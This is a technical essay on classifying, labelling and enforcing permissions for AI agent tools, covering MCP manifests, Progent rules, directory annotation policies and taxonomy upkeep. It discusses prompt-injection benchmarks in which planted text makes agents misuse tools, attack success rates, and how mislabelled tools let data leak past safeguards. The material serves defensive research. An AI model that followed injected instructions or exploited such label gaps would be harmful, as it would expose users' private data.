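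### What survives a change of names

Suppose a company replaces all five of the example agent's tools with other suppliers' products. A list that allows `read_file` and requires approval for `send_email` becomes useless. The rule "ask before sending data outside the company" still matches what the company wants, but the host can't apply it until someone works out which new tools send data.

A system built on capabilities therefore still needs a list of tools. In *AgentCap* (2026), agents receive short-lived permissions for particular capabilities. Before issuing a permission, the policy engine looks up the requested tool in a catalogue that links tools to capabilities, and refuses the call if this or any other check fails.

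When rules refer to capabilities, a maintainer has only one list of tools to update. A company might have separate rules for approvals, logging and unattended work, each naming a dozen tools. If the rules refer to capabilities instead, the maintainer relabels a changed tool once, and the new label determines which rules apply to it.

Capability categories seem to go out of date slowly. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) defined 18 capabilities for MCP servers, such as reading files, running commands and using the camera. They adapted the list from Android's phone permissions, dropping or merging some and adding others that desktop computers need. When they asked developers to check the results for their own servers, nobody named a missing capability. Only about 20 developers gave an assessment, but it's encouraging that a vocabulary for phone apps needed so few changes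 to suit agent tools.

A tool's classification goes out of date much faster than the category's definition. In Kim and Kang's DBHub example, an update stopped the server from changing data in read-only mode, so its correct classification changed even though "can change data" still meant the same thing.

A lasting category is also of little use if people can't agree on which tools belong in it. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), the researchers and an independent rater disagreed about 27 of 150 tools. For 20 of those, the researchers chose "write" and the rater chose "administer".

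### Labels and limits

A capability description is only a label unless a limit, such as an account without write permission or a sandbox without network access, enforces it by making the excluded action fail.

The difference between labeling a tool read-only and enforcing that limit matters most when the tool changes. Suppose an update makes `read_file` save a copy of each file it opens. If the tool only has a read-only label, the label is now wrong and probably nobody notices. If the tool runs under an account that can't write, the save fails and someone has to find out why. Enforcement makes such changes visible, though it will sometimes break a harmless update too.

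Limits can also go out of date. If a colleague moves payroll files into the project folder, `read_file` can read them even though its permissions haven't changed.

### AgentBound's manifests

AgentBound uses both labels and limits. Each server comes with a manifest, a file that lists the capabilities the server needs, and a container enforces the list. For a server that offers `read_file`, it would work like this:

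1. The manifest lists "read files", but not "write files" or "use the network".
2. When the agent starts, the user approves a particular folder for reading.
3. The server starts inside the container with access to that folder and nothing else.
4. If the server tries to write a file or contact the internet, the attempt fails.

The manifest contains no tool names, so a developer can rename every tool on the server without affecting it. But it covers the whole server, so if one tool needs network access, all the others get it too.

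Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers from their code and documentation. They sent 96 of these to the servers' developers, about three quarters of whom never replied. Of the 21 who gave a clear verdict, 17 accepted the manifest as it was, which gives the paper's headline accuracy of 80.9%.

The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two matched in 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions (96.4%), but even an empty manifest would have matched in roughly 80%, because a typical server needs only about three of the 17 capabilities compared.

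In 23 of the 29 mismatches, the generated manifest left out a capability that the person included. This is the safer mistake, because the server stops working and someone notices. In the other six, the generated manifest gave the server more access than the person thought it needed.

Bühler and colleagues tested the enforcement on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. The container stopped the attacks on eight servers and failed to stop them on five. The last server combined several attacks, and the container could stop only some of them. Using the container added less than a millisecond to an ordinary operation and up to about 0.4 seconds to a server's start.

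The container stopped one attack in which a maps server began contacting a different internet address, because it didn't allow connections to that address. It missed another attack that used harmful database commands, because the server needed access to its database and the container couldn't tell harmful commands from proper ones.

Remote services have the same problem. The container can restrict the example agent's mail server to the company's mail provider, but it can't stop the server from deleting the mailbox there. To prevent that, the company would have to limit the account the server uses to log in.

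### Progent's rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, enforce privileges at the tool call instead of around the server. Their rules name a tool and set conditions on its arguments, such as "allow `send_slack_msg` only if the recipient is alice". Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, and writes rules that allow only what the task seems to need.
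2. Ordinary code checks each call against the rules.
3. When a tool returns new information, the model may propose new rules.
4. A logic solver compares the old and new rules. If the new rules allow only calls that the old ones already allowed, they take effect at once. Otherwise, they need approval.

Step 4 resembles the comparison that *SchemaCaps* makes when an update changes a tool's arguments.

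Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two collections of tasks in which planted text is meant to make an agent misuse its tools. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. These results assume a careless approver who accepts every proposed expansion. When a person reviewed the rules properly on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the updates needed approval.

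Progent's rules are closer to a list of tools than to capability descriptions, because each rule names a tool. They stay up to date because a model writes new rules for every task, using the tools' current names.

Standing rules that people write for all tasks don't have this advantage. If a company forbids `delete_file` and the developer renames it `remove_item`, the ban no longer covers the tool, and the rules for the current task may allow it if the model classifies it as necessary.

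Misleading names and descriptions can still cause mistakes. In most of Progent's failures on ASB, the attacker's tool closely resembled a harmless one. The tests also used fixed sets of tools, so they don't show how well the rules would work after a year of tool updates. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a later assessment, points out that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete rules, and that people easily make mistakes when writing them by hand.

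Later systems add more detail to the rules. In *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a permission covers a tool, its effect, where its arguments may come from and how often the agent may use it. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the recipient has to come from the bill the user named, even if another message suggests a different account. With one of the tested models, *ToolFence* cut the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark from 21.2% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by 2 percentage points.

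### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

Capability descriptions are most clearly better than lists when the danger comes from a combination of tools, as with Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The Model Context Protocol blog points out that people often combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session and can't be judged from any single tool's label.

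*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) measured how common these capabilities are among 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers. A language model read each server's tool definitions and decided which of the three capabilities each tool had, and three people checked its answers. The researchers then had an agent call the candidate tools to see what they really did.

The first stage picked out 5,666 tools, or 46% of the total. Running them confirmed a risky capability in 1,062 (8.7%).

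| Confirmed capability | Tools |
| :--- | :--- |
| Brings in outside content that an attacker could have written | 487 |
| Reads private data | 406 |
| Sends chosen text to an outside destination | 190 |
| More than one of these | 19 |
| All three | 2 |

The 8.7% is probably too low. About 30% of the servers needed access keys that the researchers had trouble getting, others depended on software that was costly to set up, and some didn't run reliably. An unconfirmed tool may therefore be just as risky as a confirmed one.

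People agreed with 85.5% of the capabilities the model flagged (its precision), and the model flagged 98.0% of the capabilities people identified (its recall). That makes it a useful first filter, although people saw the model's reasoning when they checked its answers and may have agreed too readily. Both the model and the people also judged tools by their descriptions, which can claim much more than a tester can demonstrate, as the much smaller number of confirmed tools shows.

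Only 19 of the 1,062 confirmed tools had more than one of the three capabilities, so someone reviewing tools one at a time would almost never see the dangerous combination of all three. There are more than 37 million ways to pick one tool from each capability group, which is too many to list by name. With capability labels, one rule covers them all by blocking or questioning any call that would add the third capability to a session that already has two.

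*ToolGuardian* (2026) can enforce rules of this kind. For example, it can stop the agent from opening a network connection after reading sensitive local data, even if the agent may do either one separately.

The rule works only if the labels are complete. In the example agent, `search_web` brings in untrusted content, but it also sends text to an outside company. An agent that has read a confidential file could put part of it in a search query. `read_file` and `search_web` together therefore provide all three capabilities without `send_email`, and labeling both "read" would hide this.

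*ChainCaps* (2026) follows the data instead of the session. Each piece of data carries a list of places it may go, and anything the agent makes from several pieces may go only where all of them may go:

destinations for a summary = destinations for source A ∩ destinations for source B

If one source is a confidential report that the agent may show only to the user, the agent can't email a summary of it to a customer. The agent could still email something it found on a public web page, which a rule for the whole session might block.

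### One wrong label is enough

*ChainCaps* names label quality as the main obstacle to using the method. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (Karunanithi, 2026) reports that in one test with labels written by experts, ChainCaps blocked every attack and every harmless task succeeded. With naive labels, it blocked 27.3% of the attacks and only half of the harmless tasks succeeded.

Average accuracy makes a set of labels look safer than it is, because an attacker needs only one gap. If each label has a chance *p* of being wrong, and the mistakes are independent, then for *M* labels

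chance of at least one gap = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*

Suppose 8% of the labels on confidential data sources wrongly allow the data to leave. The chance that at least one source has such a label is 22% with three sources and 99% with 60, although the labels would still block 92% of individual attempts.

Karunanithi also tested this on 114 tools from four real MCP servers. Fifteen language models each labelled all the tools, 93 of which returned restricted data. On average, their labels blocked 89% of attempts to send that data to an outside website, but nine of the 15 sets of labels had at least one gap. Six sets still had a gap when the models also received a written policy. With the policy, the three strongest models made one such mistake in 279 decisions, which was enough to leave a gap in one of their sets.

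Real mistakes aren't independent, which makes a gap less likely. A model that is too lenient about one tool tends to be lenient about others, so the mistakes collect in a few sets and more sets have none. Karunanithi estimates that 60 labels by one author behave like about five independent decisions. At the same 8% error rate, this lowers the chance of a gap from 99% to about 35%. An attacker also might not find a gap that exists.

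The formula also matters for upkeep, because each update is another chance for a label to become wrong. If 1% of updates gave a tool a new way to send data out without notice, a company that installed 100 updates would have a 63% chance of getting at least one such update. The 1% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real rate. Lists of tool names have the same weakness, but limiting the network connection would block many of these new routes at once.

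### Five hard cases

The table compares the approaches on tools that are hard to classify. The last column applies only if the company can set the limit, which isn't always possible with a remote service.

| Case | List of names | Capability label | Enforced limit |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| `delete_file` becomes `remove_item` | The old rule no longer matches | Correct once someone labels the new name | Deletion fails under either name |
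| A shell | One entry covers every command | Every capability applies | Can confine it to one folder and cut off the network |
| A browser | Names such as `click` reveal very little | It can do whatever the signed-in user can do | Can restrict the sites and accounts it uses |
| A read-only query that leaks data | "Read" is correct but misses the leak | Needs a second label for sending data outside | Stops the leak unless it goes to an approved destination |
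| `create_repository`, which can create public or private repositories | One rule for both, unless it also checks arguments | Has to assume the public version | An account that can only create private repositories prevents publication |

When a tool is renamed or a new one is added, it gets the right label only if someone or something reads its definition. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a server that adds a `delete_repository` tool in an update. Almost all hosts would make the tool available to the agent without asking anyone. A company's rule "never delete repositories" wouldn't protect it until the new tool had a label, but using an account without permission to delete repositories would protect it immediately.

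An enforced limit can make a shell much less dangerous, but only by making it less useful. For example, a coding agent often needs the network to install software. Someone or something also still has to judge each command the limit allows. A browser is harder to limit because the same action, a click, can close a window or submit a payment. Progent's rules don't cover clicks on a screen, though Shi, He and colleagues suggest that future rules could limit the agent to certain regions of the screen.

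When a tool's effect depends on its arguments, rules about arguments are better than rules about tools. *Sapien* (2026) compared a plain list of allowed tools with rules that could also check arguments and earlier calls, using 212 attacks that aimed to misuse tools the user's task required. With one model, the list blocked 32.4% of the attacks and the finer rules blocked 64.6%. In most of the attacks the finer rules missed, the harm depended on what the content meant, such as whether the user would want to send a particular message.

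A label for a tool with several functions also has to include all of them. In a test of the policy language in *Agenra* (2026), a tool performed several operations in one call, but its list of effects left out a deletion, and the system let the deletion through. The same mistake could happen with GitHub's merged tools if a maintainer copied the description and overlooked a new method.

### When a label fits almost everything

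A capability label stops being useful for decisions when it applies to nearly every tool. These are the most common capabilities in the manifests that Bühler and colleagues generated.

| Capability | Share of 296 servers |
| :--- | :--- |
| Use the network | 83.1% |
| Read settings and keys from the computer's environment | 79.6% |
| Read files | 74.1% |
| Write files | 49.3% |

If a company required approval for every server that can use the network, five in six servers would need approval. The company would soon have to allow network access in general, and the label would no longer affect approvals. The label is still useful for enforcing limits, because the company can restrict each server to the one address it needs.

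Narrower wording also helps. Zhao and colleagues asked whether a tool could send text of the agent's choosing to an outside destination, and confirmed this for only 1.6% of tools. The true share is probably higher because they couldn't run every tool, and they also used a different sample. But most of the gap must come from the narrower question. A weather tool, for example, needs network access but normally can't send a confidential report to a stranger.

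The label for a shell, "can run commands", has a different fault. Few of the 296 servers needed to run commands, so the label separates those servers from the rest very well, but it doesn't distinguish a command that lists files from one that erases them. That makes it a good reason to sandbox the shell or check each command, but a poor basis for a single rule about everything the shell does.

Adding more specific labels to such a tool can make matters worse by making the list look complete. When Bühler and colleagues had the models use Android's own permissions, some servers received labels such as "read text messages" and "camera". These servers controlled a phone plugged into the computer by running commands on that computer, a more serious capability that anyone who saw only the phone permissions would have missed.

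### The comparison that is missing

No one seems to have run the test that would settle whether capability descriptions last longer than lists of tools, which would require freezing both at the same time and then applying them to later tools. The closest study is Yan's comparison of four ways to assign action labels such as "send", "spend" and "delete" to 120 MCP tools, which three people had also labelled independently.

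| Method | All labels correct | Main action correct |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Language model reading the definition | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Broad read, write or administer level | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Labels copied from the most similar other tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The model beat keyword matching by a much larger margin on the full set of labels than on the main action. Keyword matching will usually find "delete" in `delete_file`, but it misses secondary effects that the tool's definition only implies.

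Yan had used 20 of the tools to improve the model's instructions. On the other 100, the model got every label right for 69.0% of the tools. Those 100 hadn't been used to improve the instructions, but they weren't necessarily released later. The "correct" labels came from the definitions, so they could be wrong about what the tools actually do.

Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten difficult tools, and five of the tools received different action labels in different runs. Ten clear-cut tools got the same labels every time. A maintainer who relabels everything after each update could therefore see labels change for tools that haven't changed, and should compare any new label with the old one before replacing it.

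All four methods also assigned the same categories. The comparison shows that reading a definition works better than matching words in it, but not whether categories outlast names. An experiment that could answer that might run as follows:

1. Choose a past date, and collect the tools that a few hundred servers offered then. Package archives such as npm keep the old versions.
2. Give two teams the same number of hours and the same goals, such as "ask before anything leaves the company". One writes rules for named tools and name patterns. The other writes capability categories and labels the tools.
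3. Freeze both, and apply them to every release from the following year.
4. Run a second version of each in which a language model updates the list or the labels after every release.
5. Have people who haven't seen either taxonomy read the code and run the tools in test accounts, to establish what each tool can do.
6. Count the harmful calls that each version allows without asking, the harmless calls that it stops, and the hours people spend on corrections.

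Step 4 is essential. If the experiment compared a list that was never updated with labels that a model kept updating, the labels would probably do better, but the updating could be the only reason. A model could update a list of names just as often.

The results should also be reported separately for new tools, renamed tools, tools whose definition changed, and tools whose behaviour changed while their definition stayed the same. Renewed labels will probably do well on the renamed tools. In the last group, neither approach has any information about the change, so a third version that runs the same tools under enforced limits would show how much harm the limits prevent when both kinds of record are wrong.

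## Who should maintain a taxonomy, and how much work is it?

The company that runs an agent should have the final say over its taxonomy, because it knows best which data and accounts the tools can reach. Others can supply much of the information it needs. Tool authors know what they changed, and directories and hosts can compare definitions for many users at once. The work depends mainly on how often labels become wrong, which nobody has measured. For a company with 400 tools, reviewing every label quarterly would take 1,600 reviews a year. Under plausible assumptions, it would do better to review tools when their definitions change and check every label once a year.

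### What each group knows and wants

The third column is a judgement based on each group's position.

| Group | What it can see | What it has reason to get right | What it does now |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Tool authors | The code and every change to it | Agents choosing the tool and using it successfully | Some set annotations, but many don't |
| Tool directories | The definitions on every listed server | Keeping out harmful tools without driving developers away | Require some annotations, with varying checks after listing |
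| Host developers | Definitions and calls | Few accidents and few interruptions | Set defaults, built-in lists and classifiers |
| Deploying organisations | Their own data, accounts and rules | Avoiding their own losses | Write rules, and sometimes compare definitions |
| Standards groups | Proposals from many developers | Labels that many products can use | Define annotations, but don't label tools |
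| Governments | Public tools and incident reports | Comparable figures and early warnings | Publish category schemes and track trends |

Authors know the most about a tool but gain little from a frank risk label, since only reassuring labels save their users any prompts.

Host developers could do more with the labels they receive. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported in March that most clients treated any installed server as trusted and made no further distinctions. No client showed annotations in its approval prompts, so a correct label rarely reached the person deciding whether to approve.

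An organisation that deploys agents can check for changes in tool definitions itself. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes software that compares current tool schemas with a stored copy and detects additions, removals and modifications. Someone still has to decide what each change means, and a small organisation may have nobody with the time.

### What the directories require

OpenAI and Anthropic both run directories where users can find MCP servers, and both require tool annotations. *MCP submission blocked*, a developer's forum post, quotes the rule in OpenAI's submission form that every tool must set the read-only, destructive and open-world labels to true or false. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, developers must also explain why each value fits. The explanation can't override the label, even if it describes the tool as "functionally read-only".

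Anthropic's directory requires each tool to have a title and whichever of the read-only and destructive labels applies. Claude can run read-only tools without confirmation for each call, but it always prompts the user before running destructive ones. According to Anthropic, missing annotations were the most common reason for rejection, at 30%. The directory also rejects catch-all tools that accept both reading and writing requests, so maintainers don't have to give one label to both.

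The two directories differ most in how they treat a server after listing it.

| Change to a listed remote server | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| New tool | Unavailable until it passes automated checks | Available after the developer deploys it |
| Changed definition | The old definition stays in use until the new one passes | Claude loads the new definition at its next connection |
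| New behaviour behind the same definition | Takes effect without review | Takes effect without resubmission |

OpenAI has relaxed the rule that jbrodriguez ran into. Its *Upload and submit your plugin* explains that OpenAI now scans listed servers daily and judges each tool separately. If `send_email` gained a `bcc` argument, agents would keep the old definition until the new one passed.

OpenAI keeps a copy of the definition but not of the server's code, so changes to the live server take effect before a scan can find them. A change like the fake Postmark server's could therefore get past the scans.

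Anthropic's rules for remote servers leave more to the developer. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* stated that changed tools had no scheduled re-review. By December, Anthropic had dropped that sentence, though developers still didn't need to resubmit a server to change its tools. The directory policy provides for ongoing reviews but gives no timetable. Anthropic does require a new review when a developer renames a listed server, even though adding a delete tool may matter much more to users.

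Anthropic checks plugins, which are packages of files, more closely. It scans each new version and keeps offering the previous one if the new version fails. It can do this because the files are in a repository it can read, which usually isn't true of a remote server's code.

A listing is also weak evidence that a label is true. By default, Anthropic scans a server automatically and lists it as a "Community" connector. Some servers later get a "Verified" review, in which a person tests each tool, but Anthropic warns that this isn't a security audit.

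The directories define "destructive" differently. MCP's definition leaves out `send_email`, while OpenAI's covers any irreversible outcome, including a sent message. Anthropic's criteria apply the label to tools that modify or delete data. The label doesn't show the host which definition its author used.

The official MCP registry can't check any of this, because its entries contain no tool definitions.

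### The Interest Group and CAISI

The Model Context Protocol's Tool Annotations Interest Group would be a natural place to settle such differences, but it can only make recommendations. Its April 2026 charter lists two facilitators, Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, and participants from Cloudflare and Microsoft, but sets no meeting schedule. The group collects real uses of annotations, assesses whether the existing four are adequate, and advises on proposals. Its open questions include how annotations should work with human approval and whether a few well-defined labels are better than a larger vocabulary.

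New tool annotations probably won't arrive soon. In October 2026, none of the proposals for them was on Model Context Protocol's list of accepted and final proposals. Tool annotations are also not among the priorities in the November roadmap, and proposals outside those priorities face a longer queue and a higher bar. The next specification is due on March 30, 2027, and Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) requires proposals to be final and merged two and a half months earlier, or by about mid-January. A proposal that misses the deadline would have to wait until at least September.

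The roadmap includes content annotations, which mark who the content is for and how important it is. Most developers haven't adopted them, and the maintainers may retire them if they aren't useful. New risk labels could fail the same way if hosts don't act on them.

CAISI published two category schemes from its January 2025 workshop. NIST invites people to adapt them and email comments, but it sets no date for revising them and doesn't label individual products. It leaves applying the categories to others, such as Stein and the UK authorities that tried tracking payment tools. This division of work is reasonable because a government can compare trends and incidents across companies but can't see which accounts a particular company's agent uses.

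### How quickly labels go out of date

A simple model shows how the review schedule affects the number of wrong labels. Suppose every label has the same constant risk of going wrong, and a reviewer corrects every wrong label found. Then

share wrong just before review = 1 − exp(−*rT*)

Here *r* is the rate at which labels go wrong per year, *T* is the number of years between reviews, and exp(−*rT*) is the chance that a label is still right after *T* years. The examples below assume *r* = 0.5, so a label stays right for two years on average.

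| Review of all 400 tools | Reviews a year | Wrong just before review | Wrong on average |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Yearly | 400 | 39% | 21% |
| Quarterly | 1,600 | 12% | 6% |
| Monthly | 4,800 | 4% | 2% |

Moving from yearly to quarterly reviews cuts the average number of wrong labels from about 85 to 24 but requires 1,200 extra reviews. Moving from quarterly to monthly requires another 3,200 reviews and removes only about 16 more wrong labels.

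The assumed rate may well be too high, since many updates change only a tool's wording. If *r* were 0.1, just under 10% of labels would be wrong before a yearly review, which is better than quarterly reviews achieve at 0.5. A company should therefore estimate its own rate before choosing a schedule. It could recheck 100 random labels six months after someone last confirmed them. If eight were wrong,

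*r* = −ln(1 − 0.08) / 0.5 ≈ 0.17

A sample of 100 leaves a wide margin, from roughly 0.08 to 0.33, but that is still much better than a guess.

### Reviewing tools when they change

The alternative is to review a tool whenever its definition changes. Suppose each definition changes twice a year, and four fifths of the changes that make a label wrong are visible in the definition. A reviewer who responds immediately would do 800 reviews a year and catch those visible changes.

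The remaining fifth of changes would go unnoticed. These include new behaviour behind the same definition, wider account permissions, and a new operator at the same address. With *r* at 0.5, they make labels wrong at a rate of 0.1 per label per year, so about 10% of labels would be wrong after one year and 26% after three.

Adding a yearly review of every tool would keep the share of wrong labels below 10%, averaging about 5%. That is slightly better than quarterly reviews alone and takes 1,200 reviews instead of 1,600.

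This works only if the yearly review looks beyond the definition. A reviewer who reads the same text again will probably reach the same wrong answer. To find hidden changes, the reviewer has to read the code or security advisories, run the tool in a test account, or check what its real account can do. If that takes an hour per tool and checking a changed definition takes 15 minutes, the combined schedule takes 600 hours a year. Full quarterly reviews would take 1,600 hours, close to one person's full-time job.

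The model weights every mistake equally, though a wrong label on a payment tool can do far more harm than one on a weather tool. The company could fully review its 40 most dangerous tools every quarter and the other 360 every year. These reviews and the checks of changed definitions would take 720 hours. These totals don't include newly added tools, which need a first label under any schedule.

### Keeping versions of the taxonomy

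The categories themselves also change, which affects every rule, log and report that uses them. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has long dealt with this problem in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against computer systems. ATT&CK groups these techniques under tactics, which are goals such as avoiding detection. MITRE's *Version History* starts in January 2018, and since 2021 MITRE has released a major version every April and October.

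Several of ATT&CK's practices would suit a taxonomy of agent tools.

| ATT&CK's practice | Use in a taxonomy of agent tools |
| :--- | :--- |
| Dated releases, with old versions kept online | An auditor can look up the categories in force when an incident happened |
| Identifiers separate from names | A maintainer can rename a category without breaking rules |
| A version number for each entry | A company can see which entries changed since its last review |
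| "Revoked" entries, each with a named replacement | Software can point users from the old label to the new one |
| "Deprecated" entries, with no replacement | Old logs stay readable after a label goes out of use |
| A list of changes that software can read | A host can flag the rules that need attention |

Retired labels can also come back. In October, MITRE restored a mobile phone attack technique that had last appeared in version 11, from 2022 (*Updates*, 2026). Restoring a label would be harder if it had been deleted or its identifier had been reassigned.

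A tool taxonomy needs more than one version number, because a single number doesn't show whether the structure or the content changed. MITRE gives separate version numbers to ATT&CK's data format and to individual entries. A tool taxonomy could similarly have one number for its categories and another for its assignments of tools to categories. A maintainer who moves `create_repository` from "write" to "publish" would then update only the assignments number, because the category definitions stay the same.

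### Why relabelling breaks comparisons

Even a carefully maintained taxonomy can make old and new records hard to compare. In April, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced that version 19 had split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth", which covers hiding from a security system, and "Defense Impairment", which covers disabling one. MITRE had published its reasons in March, so users had some warning.

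Stealth kept Defense Evasion's identifier, TA0005, which caused a problem for customers of Elastic's security software, as the company's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains. Each alert stores the identifier that applied when it occurred, so a search for TA0005 can return old alerts about either kind of behaviour alongside new alerts about stealth alone. Elastic remapped the rules it supplies, but customers had to remap their own and decide, for many of them, whether the attacker was disabling something or hiding.

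The same could happen with the invented agent's "send" category. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 "send" calls a month, 700 to colleagues and 300 to outsiders. If the company creates a new category for internal messages and keeps the old identifier for external ones, its chart of "send" calls will drop by 70%, although the agent's behavior hasn't changed. Giving both categories new identifiers would prevent the confusion, and adding their counts together would continue the old series.

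Merging two categories causes less trouble than splitting one, because software can add up the old figures, though the merged records no longer show the distinction. After a split, the company has to assign each old record to one of the new categories. If the logs include recipients, software can do this for the "send" calls. Otherwise, the company can relabel a sample of old calls and estimate the rest.

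A maintainer should also record why a label changed and when the new one takes effect. The "read" label on the `git_diff` tool was wrong until the security fix, so records from before the fix need correcting. But when GitHub made new repositories private by default, the change applied only from that version onwards. Relabelling older calls as private would hide that some of them published code.

Users also need time to adapt before a label disappears. MCP's policy now requires at least 12 months between deprecating a protocol feature and removing it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The project also publishes a list of deprecated features with the recommended replacement for each. A company's internal taxonomy may not need a full year, but its maintainer should still find out which rules use a label before removing it.

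### One vocabulary or many

People disagree about whether organisations should share one vocabulary of risk or each build their own. The strongest argument for sharing is that it avoids repeated work. If 1,000 companies use the same mail server, one good description of its tools could save most of them from investigating it separately. Shared labels also let a host detect dangerous combinations of tools from different servers, and let investigators count similar incidents across companies.

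MCP lets developers attach private labels to a tool in a section called `_meta`, but a standard host won't act on a label it doesn't recognise. ATT&CK shows that many organisations can share a large vocabulary. Its October 2026 release has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone. Suppliers such as Elastic can update their standard rules for all their customers at once.

The case for separate schemes is that companies face different risks and use labels differently. According to Model Context Protocol, developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more annotations than MCP offers. A vocabulary detailed enough for a bank would burden a hobbyist, who would probably ignore most of it. A company can also add a category to its own scheme in an afternoon, while a change to MCP has to wait for one of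 its two yearly releases.

Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, reviewed an early draft of the proposal for governance labels and objected that it wasn't clear how the labels would change a client's behavior. A company designing its own scheme can answer that question more easily because it also writes the rules.

Tool authors, directories and standards groups should share descriptions of what tools can do, and each company should write its own rules for using them. Whether `send_email` can send text to any address is a fact about the tool, so companies that use the same version can share the answer. Each company has to decide for itself whether a message to a supplier needs approval.

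Some labels, such as "open-world", are harder to divide this way. For these, the MCP maintainers suggest trying a private label in `_meta` first, then proposing it as a shared label once there is evidence that it works. A company that does this should record how its private labels correspond to the shared ones and recheck the record whenever either set changes.
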